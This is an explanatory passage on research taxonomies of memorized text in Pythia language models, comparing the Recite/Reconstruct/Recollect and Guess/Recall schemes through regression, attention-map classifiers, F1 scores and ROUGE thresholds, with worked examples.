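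Recollect contains whatever the other rules don't catch, so every template the detector misses makes it larger. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that their templates are not comprehensive, and that recollected code consists largely of patterns their two rules don't cover. Dentan and colleagues also found a text that plainly belongs in Reconstruct but is labeled Recollect.

The recollected prose is also puzzling, because much of it is legal or religious text, like the passage from Luke, which one would expect to be common in the corpus. The same words may occur often but be split into tokens differently each time, which would hide the copies from an exact count. Prashanth and colleagues tested this by counting texts with similar meaning and similar spelling. If hidden copies were responsible, rare texts with more such matches should be memorized more often. They found no such effect, and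 in some tests the relation was negative. They suspect that the model memorizes the small differences between versions, such as those between translations of a verse or in the numbering of a legal clause.

### A test for whether categories are real

A division of memorized texts into three groups could be arbitrary. Prashanth and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether such categories are "natural kinds", the philosophical term for categories that reflect real divisions in the world. If they are, the relations between features should differ from one category to the next.

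The extreme case is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined. In the following invented figures, each cell gives the number of memorized texts out of all texts of that type:

| | Unpredictable prefix | Predictable prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with many copies | 90 of 100 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Texts with few copies | 180 of 900 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
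| All texts | 270 of 1,000 (27%) | 730 of 1,000 (73%) |

In both groups, the model memorizes a larger share of the texts with unpredictable prefixes. Combining the groups without accounting for the number of copies reverses this pattern, because most texts with predictable prefixes also have many copies.

Large differences in the strength of a relation also count in the test, even without a full reversal. Prashanth and colleagues found significant differences between their three categories and conclude that the taxonomy expresses "some natural kinds".

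That conclusion is statistical. Of the features, only perplexity comes from the model, and the rest describe the text or the corpus. A single process could produce different relations between the features and memorization in different ranges. For example, practice helps a beginner at the piano more than an expert, even if both learn by the same mechanism. The test can show that treating the categories separately helps predict memorization, but not whether the model processes them differently.

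### Predicting which texts the model memorizes

Prashanth and colleagues also tested the categories by prediction. They used logistic regression, which computes the probability of memorization as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))),

where each x is a feature of the text, each w is a learned weight and b is a constant. The features included the duplicate count, the number of texts with similar meaning, the frequency of the individual tokens, how far the text can be compressed, and the perplexity of the prefix and of the suffix. For texts that the models had not necessarily memorized, they took a random 3 percent of the Pile and kept the first 64 tokens of each sequence.

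They compared three set-ups. The first used one regression for all texts. The second used three regressions, one each for the recitation, reconstruction and recollection candidates. The third also used three regressions, but a computer search chose the groups, to control for the possibility that three regressions do better than one simply because they have more adjustable weights. The search grouped texts first by compressibility and then by duplicate count.

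The searched groups did slightly better than the single regression on most measures. The hand-made taxonomy was more accurate than both and gave better-calibrated probabilities, except on recollection candidates, where its precision (the share of texts flagged as memorized that the model has in fact memorized) was low.

Precision tends to be low where memorization is rare. Suppose that one recollection candidate in 400 is memorized, and that a regression catches 90 percent of the memorized texts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Out of 40,000 texts, it flags 90 of the 100 memorized ones and 798 others, so its precision is only about 10 percent. Still, predictions would be most valuable for recollection. Prashanth and colleagues note that privacy concerns centre on text that a model reproduces after few exposures, while copyright concerns may centre on heavily duplicated text.

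The win over the searched groups is also weaker evidence than it seems. The search only tried cut-offs at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each feature, so it may never have tested a duplicate count of six. One of the features, suffix perplexity, also comes close to measuring the outcome itself, because a model that reproduces a suffix exactly nearly always assigns it low perplexity.

### How the categories differ

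All three categories grow with model size, but Recollect grows by far the fastest. The table gives the number of memorized texts and each category's share, computed from the counts that Prashanth and colleagues report:

| Model | Recite | Reconstruct | Recollect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 (88.1%) | 30,430 (7.4%) | 18,468 (4.5%) |
| 1B | 878,456 (85.0%) | 49,253 (4.8%) | 105,163 (10.2%) |
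| 6.9B | 1,416,014 (84.3%) | 53,968 (3.2%) | 210,314 (12.5%) |
| 12B | 1,566,369 (83.7%) | 55,114 (2.9%) | 249,733 (13.3%) |

Recollect grows more than thirteenfold from the smallest model to the largest, Recite a little over fourfold, and Reconstruct less than twofold. The smallest models can apparently continue a simple repetition or count almost as well as the largest.

The percentages that Prashanth and colleagues report for the 12B model don't match their own counts. They report 84.56 percent for Recite, 4.10 percent for Reconstruct and 11.34 percent for Recollect, but Recollect's share is 13.35 percent when calculated from their counts. Their text says that Recollect grows from 4.49 percent at 70M to 11.34 percent at 12B. Its share grows over that range with either figure, but the reported one makes it appear to shrink between the 6.9B and 12B models.

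The mismatch matters more for their account of training. They followed the 12B model through seven snapshots and reported that the share of Reconstruct fell to 3.01 percent at 86 percent of training, then jumped to 4.10 percent at the end. They suggest the model may have made a breakthrough in generalizing more complex templates. But if the share is computed from the counts, Reconstruct ends at 2.95 percent, so there is no jump.

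They also say that memorization grows less than proportionally with training time, but their counts show the reverse over most of the run. The number of memorized texts rises more than elevenfold, from about 163,000 at 16 percent of training to 1.87 million at the end, while training grows about sixfold. Recite's share of the total barely changes, from 84.3 to 83.7 percent, so the evidence that rare texts drive late memorization is weaker than the evidence from growth across model sizes.

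According to the regression weights, recollection candidates are more likely to be memorized if they contain no rare tokens. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that rare tokens are harder to memorize because the model initially assigns them a low probability. Each additional copy makes a recollection candidate more likely to be memorized, but copies beyond the threshold make little difference for a recitation candidate.

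The method may partly explain this last result. The regressions rescale each feature linearly, and duplicate counts run from six into the tens of thousands. On that scale, the difference between six copies and fifty is tiny, so a linear model could easily miss its effect. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that memorization rises more than proportionally with duplication, though that work did not look at recitation candidates separately.

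Predictable suffixes correlate with memorization in every category, and unpredictable prefixes do in every category except Reconstruct. An unusual prefix may occur before only one suffix and so identify it uniquely, while a predictable prefix can be the start of a template. However, the paper states in its introduction that predictable prefixes help recitation, while its detailed results show the opposite.

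Prashanth and colleagues warn that regression weights can mislead, for instance when a feature has nearly the same value for every text in a category, so they also ran more general tests of dependence. They point out that their whole scheme depends on exact matching. If they had used counterfactual memorization, which depends on whether the model could produce the text without training on it, they might have found little recitation or reconstruction.

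### Other ways to sort by cause

An older distinction separates memorizing a shortcut from memorizing examples. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022), by Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov, calls these heuristic memorization and example-level memorization. A network that has learned a shortcut applies one crude rule to many inputs, while one that has memorized examples stores something about each of them separately.

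Unlike the taxonomy of Prashanth and colleagues, this scheme predicts how neurons inside the network behave. A shortcut should make neurons respond in few and similar ways, so that each neuron's activity has low entropy (it varies little) and pairs of neurons have high mutual information (one neuron's activity reveals much about the other's). Memorized examples should produce high entropy and low mutual information. Bansal and colleagues saw this difference in cases including small networks trained to separate points on concentric circles.

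Prashanth and colleagues regard their three categories as types of example-level memorization, but they did not test the prediction about entropy. The reconstruct category does not fit well within example-level memorization, because a model that continues a count is applying a general rule.

More recent work makes the line between rules and examples harder to draw. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines models that learned addition from data with some wrong answers and eventually memorized those answers too. One neuron responded strongly when the sum lay between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model memorized a particular wrong answer, the neuron kept this pattern, but its activity for that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Restoring activations from before memorization largely removed the wrong answers, and the model could still add. At least in this setting, the memory of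 a single example seems to consist of small exceptions to a general rule.

Other schemes classify memorization by its effects. According to Prashanth and colleagues, Hartmann and colleagues reviewed in 2023 which aspects of memorization matter for different purposes, such as copyright and privacy. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim memorization from factual memorization, in which a model has learned what a document states but not its wording. Both distinctions help identify which memorization is a concern, but neither explains why a model reproduces a given passage.

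In a 2023 study of machine translation, Dankers and colleagues sorted examples by counterfactual memorization, or how much training on an example changes the model's output. They linked it to rare tokens, long sequences and words split into many tokens. Rare tokens have also been found to make recollection less likely, but both results can be true because training on an unusual sentence may change a model's predictions a great deal without making the whole sentence extractable.

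Eichin and colleagues adopted the 2024 categories Recite and Recollect, with the same cut-off, to study how memorization develops during training. They first removed all code, which they found often contains boilerplate, and texts with repeating passages. This left mainly ordinary prose in both groups and removed much of what the template detector misses. They also added two control groups of unmemorized texts, one with up to five copies of each text and one with more. If a difference between Recite and Recollect also appears between the two control groups, it would be an effect of duplication in general.

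Dentan and colleagues dropped the duplicate count from the definitions. Their Guess category includes everything in Reconstruct, plus other texts whose suffix the prefix largely determines, such as passages with inexact repetition. Recall contains the remaining memorized texts, however many copies they have. Luke and the software licenses are therefore both in Recall, unless their wording is predictable from the prefix.

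Dentan and colleagues also changed the standard for choosing between schemes. They asked whether a classifier can use the model's attention weights to tell the categories apart, whereas Prashanth and colleagues had asked whether their categories help predict which texts a model memorizes. The 2024 scheme did poorly by the new standard.

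## How can a classifier trained on attention weights test a set of categories?

If a model's attention blocks process Guess and Recall texts differently, the attention maps for the two categories should differ in some regular way. A classifier given only the maps, without the words, should then be able to learn the difference and sort texts it wasn't trained on. If it keeps mixing up two categories, the line between them probably doesn't match a difference in how attention works. Dentan and colleagues presented a test based on this reasoning at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026. They trained the same kind of small classifier under many categorization schemes and compared its error rates.

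A poor score is clearer evidence against a set of categories than a good score is for it, because different kinds of text can produce different attention weights even when the same process handles them all.

### From a text to 36 maps

Every sample is a run of 64 consecutive tokens from the Pile, half prefix and half suffix. The memorized samples come from the existing Pythia list, as Prashanth and colleagues refined it. One pass of the model over all 64 tokens produces every attention map, so there is no need to generate the text step by step. For a memorized text, the model would generate the same suffix, so the maps match those from generation, apart from rounding. Rows 32 to 63 of a map feed into the predictions of the suffix tokens, and row 64 would affect only the prediction of a 65th token.

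For a text that the model has not memorized, the suffix could be either the one in the training data or the one the model would generate. Dentan and colleagues define all their samples as text from the Pile, which implies that they used the original suffix. Their published example of an unmemorized text, a passage of abstract prose about relationships, also appears with the heading "prefix and suffix" and a duplicate count of 2. But they don't discuss unmemorized texts separately, so anyone rebuilding the method would need to check the scripts they released. The choice could affect the results because language models often get stuck repeating a phrase under greedy decoding. In the maps of unmemorized texts, this repetition would add slanting lines that the original passages wouldn't produce.

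Pythia 12B produces 1,440 attention maps for each text, one for each of the 40 heads in its 36 layers. Dentan and colleagues pool the heads to get one map per layer. For each pair of tokens, they keep either the largest of the layer's 40 attention weights or their average. This leaves 36 maps of 64 by 64 cells.

Maximum pooling keeps a link that a single specialized head makes, while averaging favors links that many heads share. If one head gives a pair of tokens a weight of 0.9 and the other 39 heads give it 0, the maximum is 0.9 but the average is only 0.0225. Neither method preserves which head made the link. After maximum pooling, the weights in a row no longer add up to 1, since each cell may come from a different head.

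### Why a network designed for images suits attention maps

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, slides a small window over a grid and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Image classifiers use this to detect an edge or a texture anywhere in a photograph. The weights start random, and training adjusts them until the sums help distinguish the categories.

For example, suppose a window covers two by two cells of an attention map and has weights 1 and −1 in its top row and −1 and 1 in its bottom row. On a piece of a slanting line, where the cells contain 0.8 and 0.1 above 0.1 and 0.8, the weighted sum of the cells is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.4. On a piece of a vertical bar, with 0.8 and 0.1 in both rows, it is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0. The window therefore gives a positive sum on slanting lines and zero on vertical bars, wherever they occur.

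The patterns in attention maps move when the text moves. If a phrase begins at token 5 and again at token 25, a slanting line appears 20 cells from the main diagonal. Three extra tokens between the two occurrences move the line to 23 cells from the diagonal, but its slope stays the same and its length roughly so. Dentan and colleagues found that moving an idiom to another place in a text changed the individual weights, while the strong attention between the idiom's own tokens remained. A CNN can learn such a pattern once, while a classifier with a separate weight for every cell would have to learn it at each position from separate examples.

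The actual windows measure six by six or eight by eight cells and cover the same area in all the layers at once. They can therefore respond to combinations, such as a slanting line in layer 7 together with a vertical bar at the same place in layer 20. For Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, an eight-by-eight window has 36 × 64 = 2,304 weights.

After each of its two convolutional layers, the CNN divides the resulting grid into two-by-two blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. (This is separate from the pooling of heads, which happens before the CNN receives its input.) With eight-cell windows that stay inside the grid, the first convolution reduces the width from 64 to 57, and pooling reduces it to 28. The second round reduces it to 21 and then to 10. Each remaining value depends on an area of 25 by 25 cells in the original maps, so a small shift in a pattern makes little difference.

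The CNN can still use position, because the remaining grid goes into two fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight for every output. These layers can learn to treat a slanting line in the lower left quarter, where suffix tokens attend to the prefix, differently from the same line near the top. The final layer gives one score per category, and the CNN picks the one with the highest score.

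### Settings for training

Dentan and colleagues vary three of the CNN's settings and keep the rest fixed:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Pooling of heads | Maximum or average |
| Number of different windows (features) | 10 or 16 |
| Width of the windows | 6 or 8 cells |
| Pooling after each convolution | Maximum of each 2-by-2 block |
| Units in the hidden fully connected layer | 64 |
| Activation function | ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero |
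| Dropout (share of values switched off at random during training) | 0.5 |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 |
| Epochs (passes through the training samples) | 3 |

The eight CNNs cover every combination of two options for each of three settings. They have between 155,415 and 325,540 parameters, far fewer than the models whose attention they classify. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the CNN assigns to the correct category, so confident mistakes increase the loss more than uncertain ones.

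For every scheme, Dentan and colleagues randomly draw 4,000 training samples and 2,000 test samples from each category. Equal numbers prevent a CNN from scoring well just by favoring a common category. Recite contains about 28 times as many of Pythia 12B's memorized texts as Reconstruct, but both count equally in the test. The score therefore reflects how distinct a category is, regardless of how much memorized text it contains.

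They repeat the procedure for Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B, and test each CNN after every epoch. This gives 2,000 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 144,000 predictions for each category of a scheme. These predictions cover only 6,000 maps, because each map receives 24 predictions, one from each of eight CNNs at three stages of training. Errors on the same map are unlikely to be independent, so the total overstates the amount of evidence.

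The training is deliberately short. With three categories, there are 12,000 training samples, or 750 batches per epoch and 2,250 over three epochs. Dentan and colleagues wanted categories distinct enough for a small network to learn quickly, because a larger classifier with more data might eventually separate almost any two categories by some faint regularity. Predictions made after the first epoch count as much as those made after the third, so a set of categories that the CNNs learn slowly scores lower even if they eventually learn it well.

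### Scoring a scheme by its worst category

The F1 score of a category combines precision, the share of the texts assigned to it that belong there, with recall, the share of its texts that the classifier finds. (This recall has nothing to do with the Recall category.) F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With counts, it is easier to calculate the F1 score as twice the number of texts correctly assigned to a category, divided by the sum of the number assigned to it and the number that belong to it.

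The following invented results show why the average can mislead. There are three categories of 2,000 texts each, and the rows give the correct category:

| | Assigned to A | Assigned to B | Assigned to C | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,900 | 0 | 100 | 0.88 |
| B | 0 | 1,900 | 100 | 0.88 |
| C | 400 | 400 | 1,200 | 0.71 |

For C, F1 is 2 × 1,200 / (1,400 + 2,000) = 0.71. The classifier gets 83 percent of all texts right, and the average F1 is about 0.82. Yet it puts 40 percent of the texts in C into the other two categories, which suggests that C is partly a mixture of them. Dentan and colleagues therefore rank schemes by the minimum F1, which is 0.71 here. They pool the predictions from all CNNs, epochs and model sizes, then compute F1 for each category and take the lowest.

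This measure suits their purpose, because a scheme meant to cover all memorized text shouldn't contain a poorly defined category. It also makes a scheme's rank depend on a single category, so two schemes could share a well-defined category and still rank far apart because they divide the remaining text differently.

Schemes with more categories are also at a disadvantage, since random guessing gets an F1 of one third with three equally large categories and only one quarter with four. To compare the two kinds, Dentan and colleagues rescale the score so that guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 1:

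F1(norm) = (F1 − F1(random)) / (1 − F1(random))

A minimum F1 of 0.70 becomes (0.70 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.55 with three categories and (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60 with four. The correction accounts only for lucky guesses, not for any added difficulty in telling apart finer categories, which lie closer together.

### Building 54 schemes from five conditions

Dentan and colleagues systematically generated candidate sets of categories as decision trees, because comparing the 2024 categories with one handpicked rival would have shown little about the alternatives in between. Every tree first checks whether a text is 32-extractable and puts texts that fail into a Non-memorized category. It then sorts the memorized texts using two types of condition.

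Conditions based on duplication compare the duplicate count with a threshold of 5, 50 or 1,000, written in square brackets. Recite[5] covers texts with more than five copies, and Recollect[5] covers those with five or fewer.

The three conditions based on completion are meant to identify texts whose prefix largely determines the suffix. Reconstruct uses the template detector of Prashanth and colleagues. Guess includes the same texts, plus any whose prefix and suffix score at least 0.5 on one of two ROUGE measures of shared wording. Code includes all source code, on the grounds that strict syntax limits what can follow.

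Three construction rules keep the trees simple:

1. A tree uses at most one condition of each type, because Dentan and colleagues regard a second one of the same type as redundant.
2. A text that meets a condition goes straight into a final category. Only texts that fail it continue to the next condition, so that every named category is defined by something the texts have, and a CNN can look for the presence of a pattern.
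3. A scheme with three categories must result from merging two categories of a scheme with four. This permits "Code or Recollect[50]" as a category, but not "Code and Recollect[50]", which might fit an overly specific pattern.

Under these rules, the order of the conditions can matter. If Recite[5] comes first, all texts with more than five copies form one category, and the completion condition divides only the rarer texts. If Recollect[5] comes first, the rarer texts form one category, and the completion condition divides the common ones. Two duplication conditions, each followed by one of three completion conditions, therefore give six trees for each threshold. If the completion condition comes first, Recite and Recollect produce the same categories, because both split the remaining texts at the same point. That adds three trees, for a total of nine per threshold and 27 across all three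 thresholds.

Among the schemes with three categories (Non-memorized and two others), three use only a completion condition and so have no threshold. Each of the three thresholds adds eight more schemes, two that use only a duplication condition and six that join one condition of each type with "or". The total is 3 + 3 × 8, which is again 27.

The same text can move around a good deal from scheme to scheme. The table sorts three published examples under the 2024 scheme, the 2025 scheme and one of the other candidates. All three schemes also have the Non-memorized category, and "Others" contains whatever memorized text remains:

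| Text | Copies | Recite[5], Reconstruct, Others | Guess, Others | Recollect[50], Code, Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News commentary on the pilot of the Germanwings crash | 783 | Recite | Others | Others |
| Drawing commands with numbers that count up | 2 | Reconstruct | Guess | Recollect |
| List of software components with nearly identical path names | 5 | Others | Guess | Recollect |

The "Others" category is Recollect in the 2024 scheme and Recall in the 2025 scheme. The maps of the drawing commands and the component list both have slanting lines in layer 7. The 2024 scheme puts these two texts in different categories, while the other two schemes keep them together. A CNN that responds to slanting lines will tend to put both texts in the same category, which counts as an error only under the 2024 scheme.

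The 54 trees include only 51 different schemes. When a tree's only condition is a duplication condition, Recite[5] and Recollect[5] divide the texts identically and differ only in which group is called "Others". The same is true at the other two thresholds. Dentan and colleagues noticed this equivalence when they counted the trees with four categories, but they tested both trees in each of the three pairs with three categories.

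The duplicates show how much the score varies by chance, because the categories within each pair are the same and only the random draw of samples and the randomness of training should differ. The minimum F1 scores within the pairs differ by 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points, though for Pythia 2.8B alone, one pair differs by 2.9 points. Since Dentan and colleagues trained each of the eight CNNs only once per scheme and model size, these pairs are among the few indications of the margin of error in their ranking. A gap of less than about one point between two schemes is probably not meaningful.

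The construction rules also limit the ranking, so the top scheme is only the best of a fairly narrow set. Every tree sorts memorized texts into two or three categories, so none divides both the common and the rare texts by predictability, which would take four. No tree separates code from other predictable text or uses two duplication thresholds at once.

### Finding the cells that decide the classification

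A CNN's score shows how well it separates the categories, but not which parts of the maps it uses. GradCAM is a standard method for highlighting the decisive parts of an image, but according to Dentan and colleagues, it stops giving useful explanations for these maps. A photograph usually has three color channels with similar content, while the stack of maps has up to 36 channels, one for each layer, with widely varying patterns. Dentan and colleagues therefore devised a four-step procedure.

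The first step is **guided backpropagation**, which estimates how much the CNN's score for a category t on a text s would rise if a given attention weight were slightly larger. It works backward through the CNN from the score to the input, like an ordinary gradient calculation, but sets negative values to zero at every layer. The result, B[s → t], has one number for each cell of each head's map.

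The CNN receives only pooled maps, so the gradient calculation must also go back through the pooling to reach individual heads. Usually, average pooling divides the gradient equally among the 40 heads, while max pooling passes all of it to the head with the largest weight.

**Step 2: subtracting the other categories.** Some cells raise the score of every category and so don't help to distinguish them. The main diagonal is an obvious candidate, since it is always strong. With N categories and t₀ as the correct one, the procedure subtracts the average for the others:

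C[s] = B[s → t₀] − (1 / (N − 1)) Σ B[s → t₁], summed over all t₁ ≠ t₀

**Step 3: clipping and normalization.** Negative values become zero, since the aim is to find cells that support the correct category. Dividing by the largest value across all layers, heads and cells puts every text on the same scale:

D[s] = max(C[s], 0) / (largest value in C[s])

**Step 4: weighting by the actual attention.** A cell can have a high value in D even if the model paid no attention there, because the gradient only describes what would happen if the attention weight increased. The procedure therefore multiplies D by the real attention weights A, takes the maximum over the heads of a layer, and averages over all texts in the category:

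Δₗ[t₀] = (1 / n) Σₛ maxₕ (Dₗʰ[s] × Aₗʰ[s])

Here l is the layer, h is the head and n is the number of texts in category t₀. The final result is a further average over all the CNNs trained on the scheme.

This example applies these steps to one Guess text, using invented numbers. It includes only one layer with two heads, and only three cells. The CNN uses average pooling, so the gradients are the same for both heads.

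| | Suffix token to itself | Suffix token to its match in the prefix | Suffix token to an unrelated prefix token |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for Guess | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B for Recall | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B for Non-memorized | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Attention weight, head 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Attention weight, head 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Largest product of D and attention | 0 | 0.4 | 0.025 |

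In the first column, the average for the other two categories is 0.7, and subtracting it from 0.6 leaves −0.1. The cell drops out even though it has the highest attention weights in the table. The cell in the last column remains after the subtraction because more attention there would have favored Guess. But the model hardly used that link, so the weighting reduces its value to 0.025. The link between the suffix token and its match in the prefix keeps a value of 0.4. If the same cell has a value of 0.2 in a second text, and the category has only these two texts, its entry in Δ is 0.3.

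Because the subtraction uses the average of the other categories, a cell can keep a positive value even when two categories share it. Suppose a cell has a value of 0.8 for Guess, 0.8 for Recall and 0 for Non-memorized. Then C is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the cell counts as evidence for Guess even though it can't distinguish Guess from Recall. A high value in Δ may therefore only mean that a cell helps tell memorized from unmemorized text. Subtracting the highest value among the other categories would avoid this, but would also discard cells that two categories share for good reason.

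Normalization also makes a text that the CNN could barely classify count as much toward the average as a clear case, because it sets the largest value in each text to 1 whether the evidence was strong or almost absent.

Each layer's Δ is a map of 64 by 64 cells that can be read like an attention map. A slanting line in the left half means that links back to matching prefix tokens helped identify the category. High values just below the main diagonal point to links between neighboring tokens. To compare the layers of Pythia 12B, Dentan and colleagues average all the cells of each layer's map. These averages are high in the lower layers for Guess and highest near the output for Recall.

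## Which categories fit the attention weights best?

The best-fitting scheme divides memorized text into Guess and Recall. With Non-memorized as the third category, it reaches a minimum F1 of 89.0 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for the 2024 scheme of Prashanth and colleagues. The table gives five of the 54 results that Dentan and colleagues report. Its first column leaves out the Non-memorized category, which every scheme has:

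| Categories of memorized text | Minimum F1 | Minimum F1, rescaled | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect | 64.7% | 53% | 79.6% |
| Recollect[50], Code, Others | 72.8% | 64% | 77.9% |
| Recite[5], Others | 80.8% | 71% | 85.1% |
| Reconstruct, Others | 87.7% | 82% | 90.7% |
| Guess, Recall | 89.0% | 84% | 89.9% |

The rescaled column corrects for the number of categories. The 2024 scheme has four categories, so its rescaled score is (64.7 − 25) / 75, or about 53 percent. Dentan and colleagues calculate 63.7 percent for the best four-category scheme and 83.6 percent for their own, so the gap remains large after the correction.

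The 2024 scheme ranks twelfth among the 27 schemes with four categories, though they describe it as performing poorly. Its score is within about one point of the scores just above and below it, which is roughly how much the scores vary by chance. It ranks sixth by mean F1. The scheme that divides memorized text into Recollect[50], Code and Others has the highest minimum F1 of the 27, but the fifteenth-highest mean.

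The two rankings differ because minimum F1 favors schemes whose categories are all about equally distinct. The F1 scores calculated from the published results are 73 percent for Recollect[50] and 75 percent for both Code and Others. In the 2024 scheme, Recite and Reconstruct score much higher, at 82 and 85 percent, but Recollect scores only 65 percent, so the scheme's low minimum F1 is mostly due to Recollect.

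### Which categories the classifiers confuse

Dentan and colleagues publish a confusion matrix for the 2024 scheme, which counts how often the CNNs assigned texts from each category to each of the four. Every row adds up to 144,000 predictions, and the rows give the correct category:

| | Non-memorized | Recite | Reconstruct | Recollect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-memorized | 121,235 | 2,791 | 1,375 | 18,599 |
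| Recite | 2,665 | 110,798 | 6,160 | 24,377 |
| Reconstruct | 149 | 278 | 129,551 | 14,022 |
| Recollect | 8,972 | 13,666 | 25,348 | 96,014 |

For texts in Recollect, 96,014 of the 144,000 predictions were right, a recall of 66.7 percent. The CNNs chose Recollect 153,012 times in total, which is the sum of the last column, so its precision is 96,014 / 153,012, or 62.7 percent. The F1 score combines the two:

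F1 = 2 × 96,014 / (153,012 + 144,000) = 0.647

The most common mistake was assigning a Recollect text to Reconstruct, which happened in 17.6 percent of predictions. Another 9.5 percent went to Recite and 6.2 percent to Non-memorized. The confusion with Reconstruct is expected because texts whose patterns the template detector misses count as Recollect but have the same slanting lines in their attention maps as Reconstruct texts.

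Reconstruct is easy to recognize. The CNNs classified 90 percent of its texts correctly and mislabeled nearly all the rest as Recollect.

The CNNs assigned Recite texts to Recollect in 16.9 percent of predictions and to Reconstruct in only 4.3 percent. The boundary at six copies therefore causes more misclassifications of Recite texts than any resemblance to templates does. Dentan and colleagues, however, write that many Recite texts have attention weights closely resembling those of Reconstruct, and that frequent misclassifications reflect this.

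The CNNs also labeled 12.9 percent of unmemorized texts as Recollect, more than they assigned to the other two memorized categories combined. Even so, they classified about two thirds of Recollect texts correctly, compared with a quarter for random guessing. The attention maps for Recollect texts are hard to tell from those of the other categories, but they are not just a random mixture of them.

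The matrix for Guess and Recall has far fewer errors. Here are the percentages, again with the correct category in the rows:

| | Non-memorized | Guess | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-memorized | 89.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Guess | 2.4% | 91.0% | 6.5% |
| Recall | 4.3% | 6.9% | 88.8% |

No category does much worse than the others. Recall has the lowest F1 score and so determines the benchmark's 89.0 percent figure, but Guess scores less than half a point higher.

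### What qualifies as Guess

A 32-extractable text belongs to Guess if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It follows a repeating or incrementing template, according to the 2024 detector.
- Its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5.
- Its ROUGE-3 score is at least 0.5.

Every other 32-extractable text belongs to Recall.

ROUGE scores measure how much wording two texts share. Researchers mostly use them to compare automatic summaries with ones that people have written. ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. If this series has c words and the texts have m and n words, the F1 version of the score is

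ROUGE-L = 2c / (m + n)

ROUGE-3 applies the same formula to runs of three consecutive words. Here c is the number of runs the texts share, and m and n are the numbers of runs in each text.

Suppose a prefix is "press the red button to open the door" and its suffix is "press the green button to close the door". Six of the eight words recur in the same order, so ROUGE-L is 0.75. ROUGE-3 is zero because every run of three words includes a changed word, so the text is in the Guess category only because of its ROUGE-L score.

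ROUGE-3 can catch texts that ROUGE-L misses. If a prefix is "sun rose over hills, rain fell on fields, snow lay in woods" and the suffix repeats the three phrases in reverse order, the longest common subsequence is one four-word phrase, so ROUGE-L is 4/12, or 0.33. But each phrase contains two three-word runs that appear in both texts, so the texts share six of their ten runs, and ROUGE-3 is 0.6.

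The definition of Guess doesn't name the two texts to compare, but they are almost certainly the prefix and the suffix. Dentan and colleagues say the threshold of 0.5 means that the prefix constrains half of the suffix tokens. The model's output and the true suffix are identical for every memorized text, so comparing them would make every score 1, or close to it, and leave Recall empty.

Their explanation of the threshold is only approximate. They calculate the scores with rouge-score, a standard library that by default compares words rather than the model's tokens and ignores punctuation and capitalization. If the prefix and suffix have the same number of words, a ROUGE-L score of 0.5 means that half of the suffix's words also occur in the prefix, in the same order. It doesn't mean that a reader could predict those words from the prefix, or that the model did.

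### The published examples

The three memorized texts that Dentan and colleagues print as examples show how these conditions work in practice.

The drawing commands connect points R23, R24 and R25 to points Y3, Y4 and Y5, so the template detector accepts them. This puts them in the Guess category, whatever their ROUGE scores.

The 2024 scheme puts the build file, which lists software components, in Recollect. Its lines repeat a long path and differ only in the last part of the name, which is "coordination" in one line and "core" in the next. The template detector rejects the text because these words neither repeat nor count up. With punctuation removed, the excerpt has 24 words. If the prefix ends about halfway, after "coordination", ten of the suffix's twelve words appear in the same order in the prefix. ROUGE-L is then 0.83 and ROUGE-3 is 0.8, so the text easily qualifies as Guess.

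The news commentary about the Germanwings pilot belongs to Recall. It is ordinary prose that follows no template, and its ROUGE-L score is only about 0.1. The words its two halves share in the same order are function words such as "the" and "in".

### Changing the ROUGE thresholds

The choice of 0.5 has little effect on the result. Dentan and colleagues tested 27 settings: nine with the same threshold for both scores, from 0.1 to 0.9, and nine for each score on its own. Some of the results were:

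| ROUGE-L threshold | ROUGE-3 threshold | Minimum F1 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 77.3% | 83.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| 0.5 | not used | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| not used | 0.5 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 89.2% | 90.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 88.4% | 90.8% |

The row with both thresholds at 0.5 is the same scheme as Guess and Recall in the main benchmark. It scored 88.8 percent here and 89.0 percent there, another sign of how much scores vary between runs. The best setting scored only 0.4 points higher than this row, and using only one of the two ROUGE scores works about as well as using both.

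Very low thresholds do much worse. With both at 0.1, a few shared function words can be enough to move ordinary prose, such as the news commentary, into Guess. The category then contains both texts with obvious repetition and texts with none, so the CNNs have no clear pattern to learn.

Setting both thresholds to 0.9 lowers the minimum F1 by only 0.4 points and raises the mean to the highest value of all 27 settings. At that level, a text that follows no template qualifies as Guess only if its suffix nearly repeats its prefix, so Guess should be close to the plain Reconstruct category. The template detector therefore seems to account for most of Guess's fit to the attention weights.

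### Where the improvement comes from

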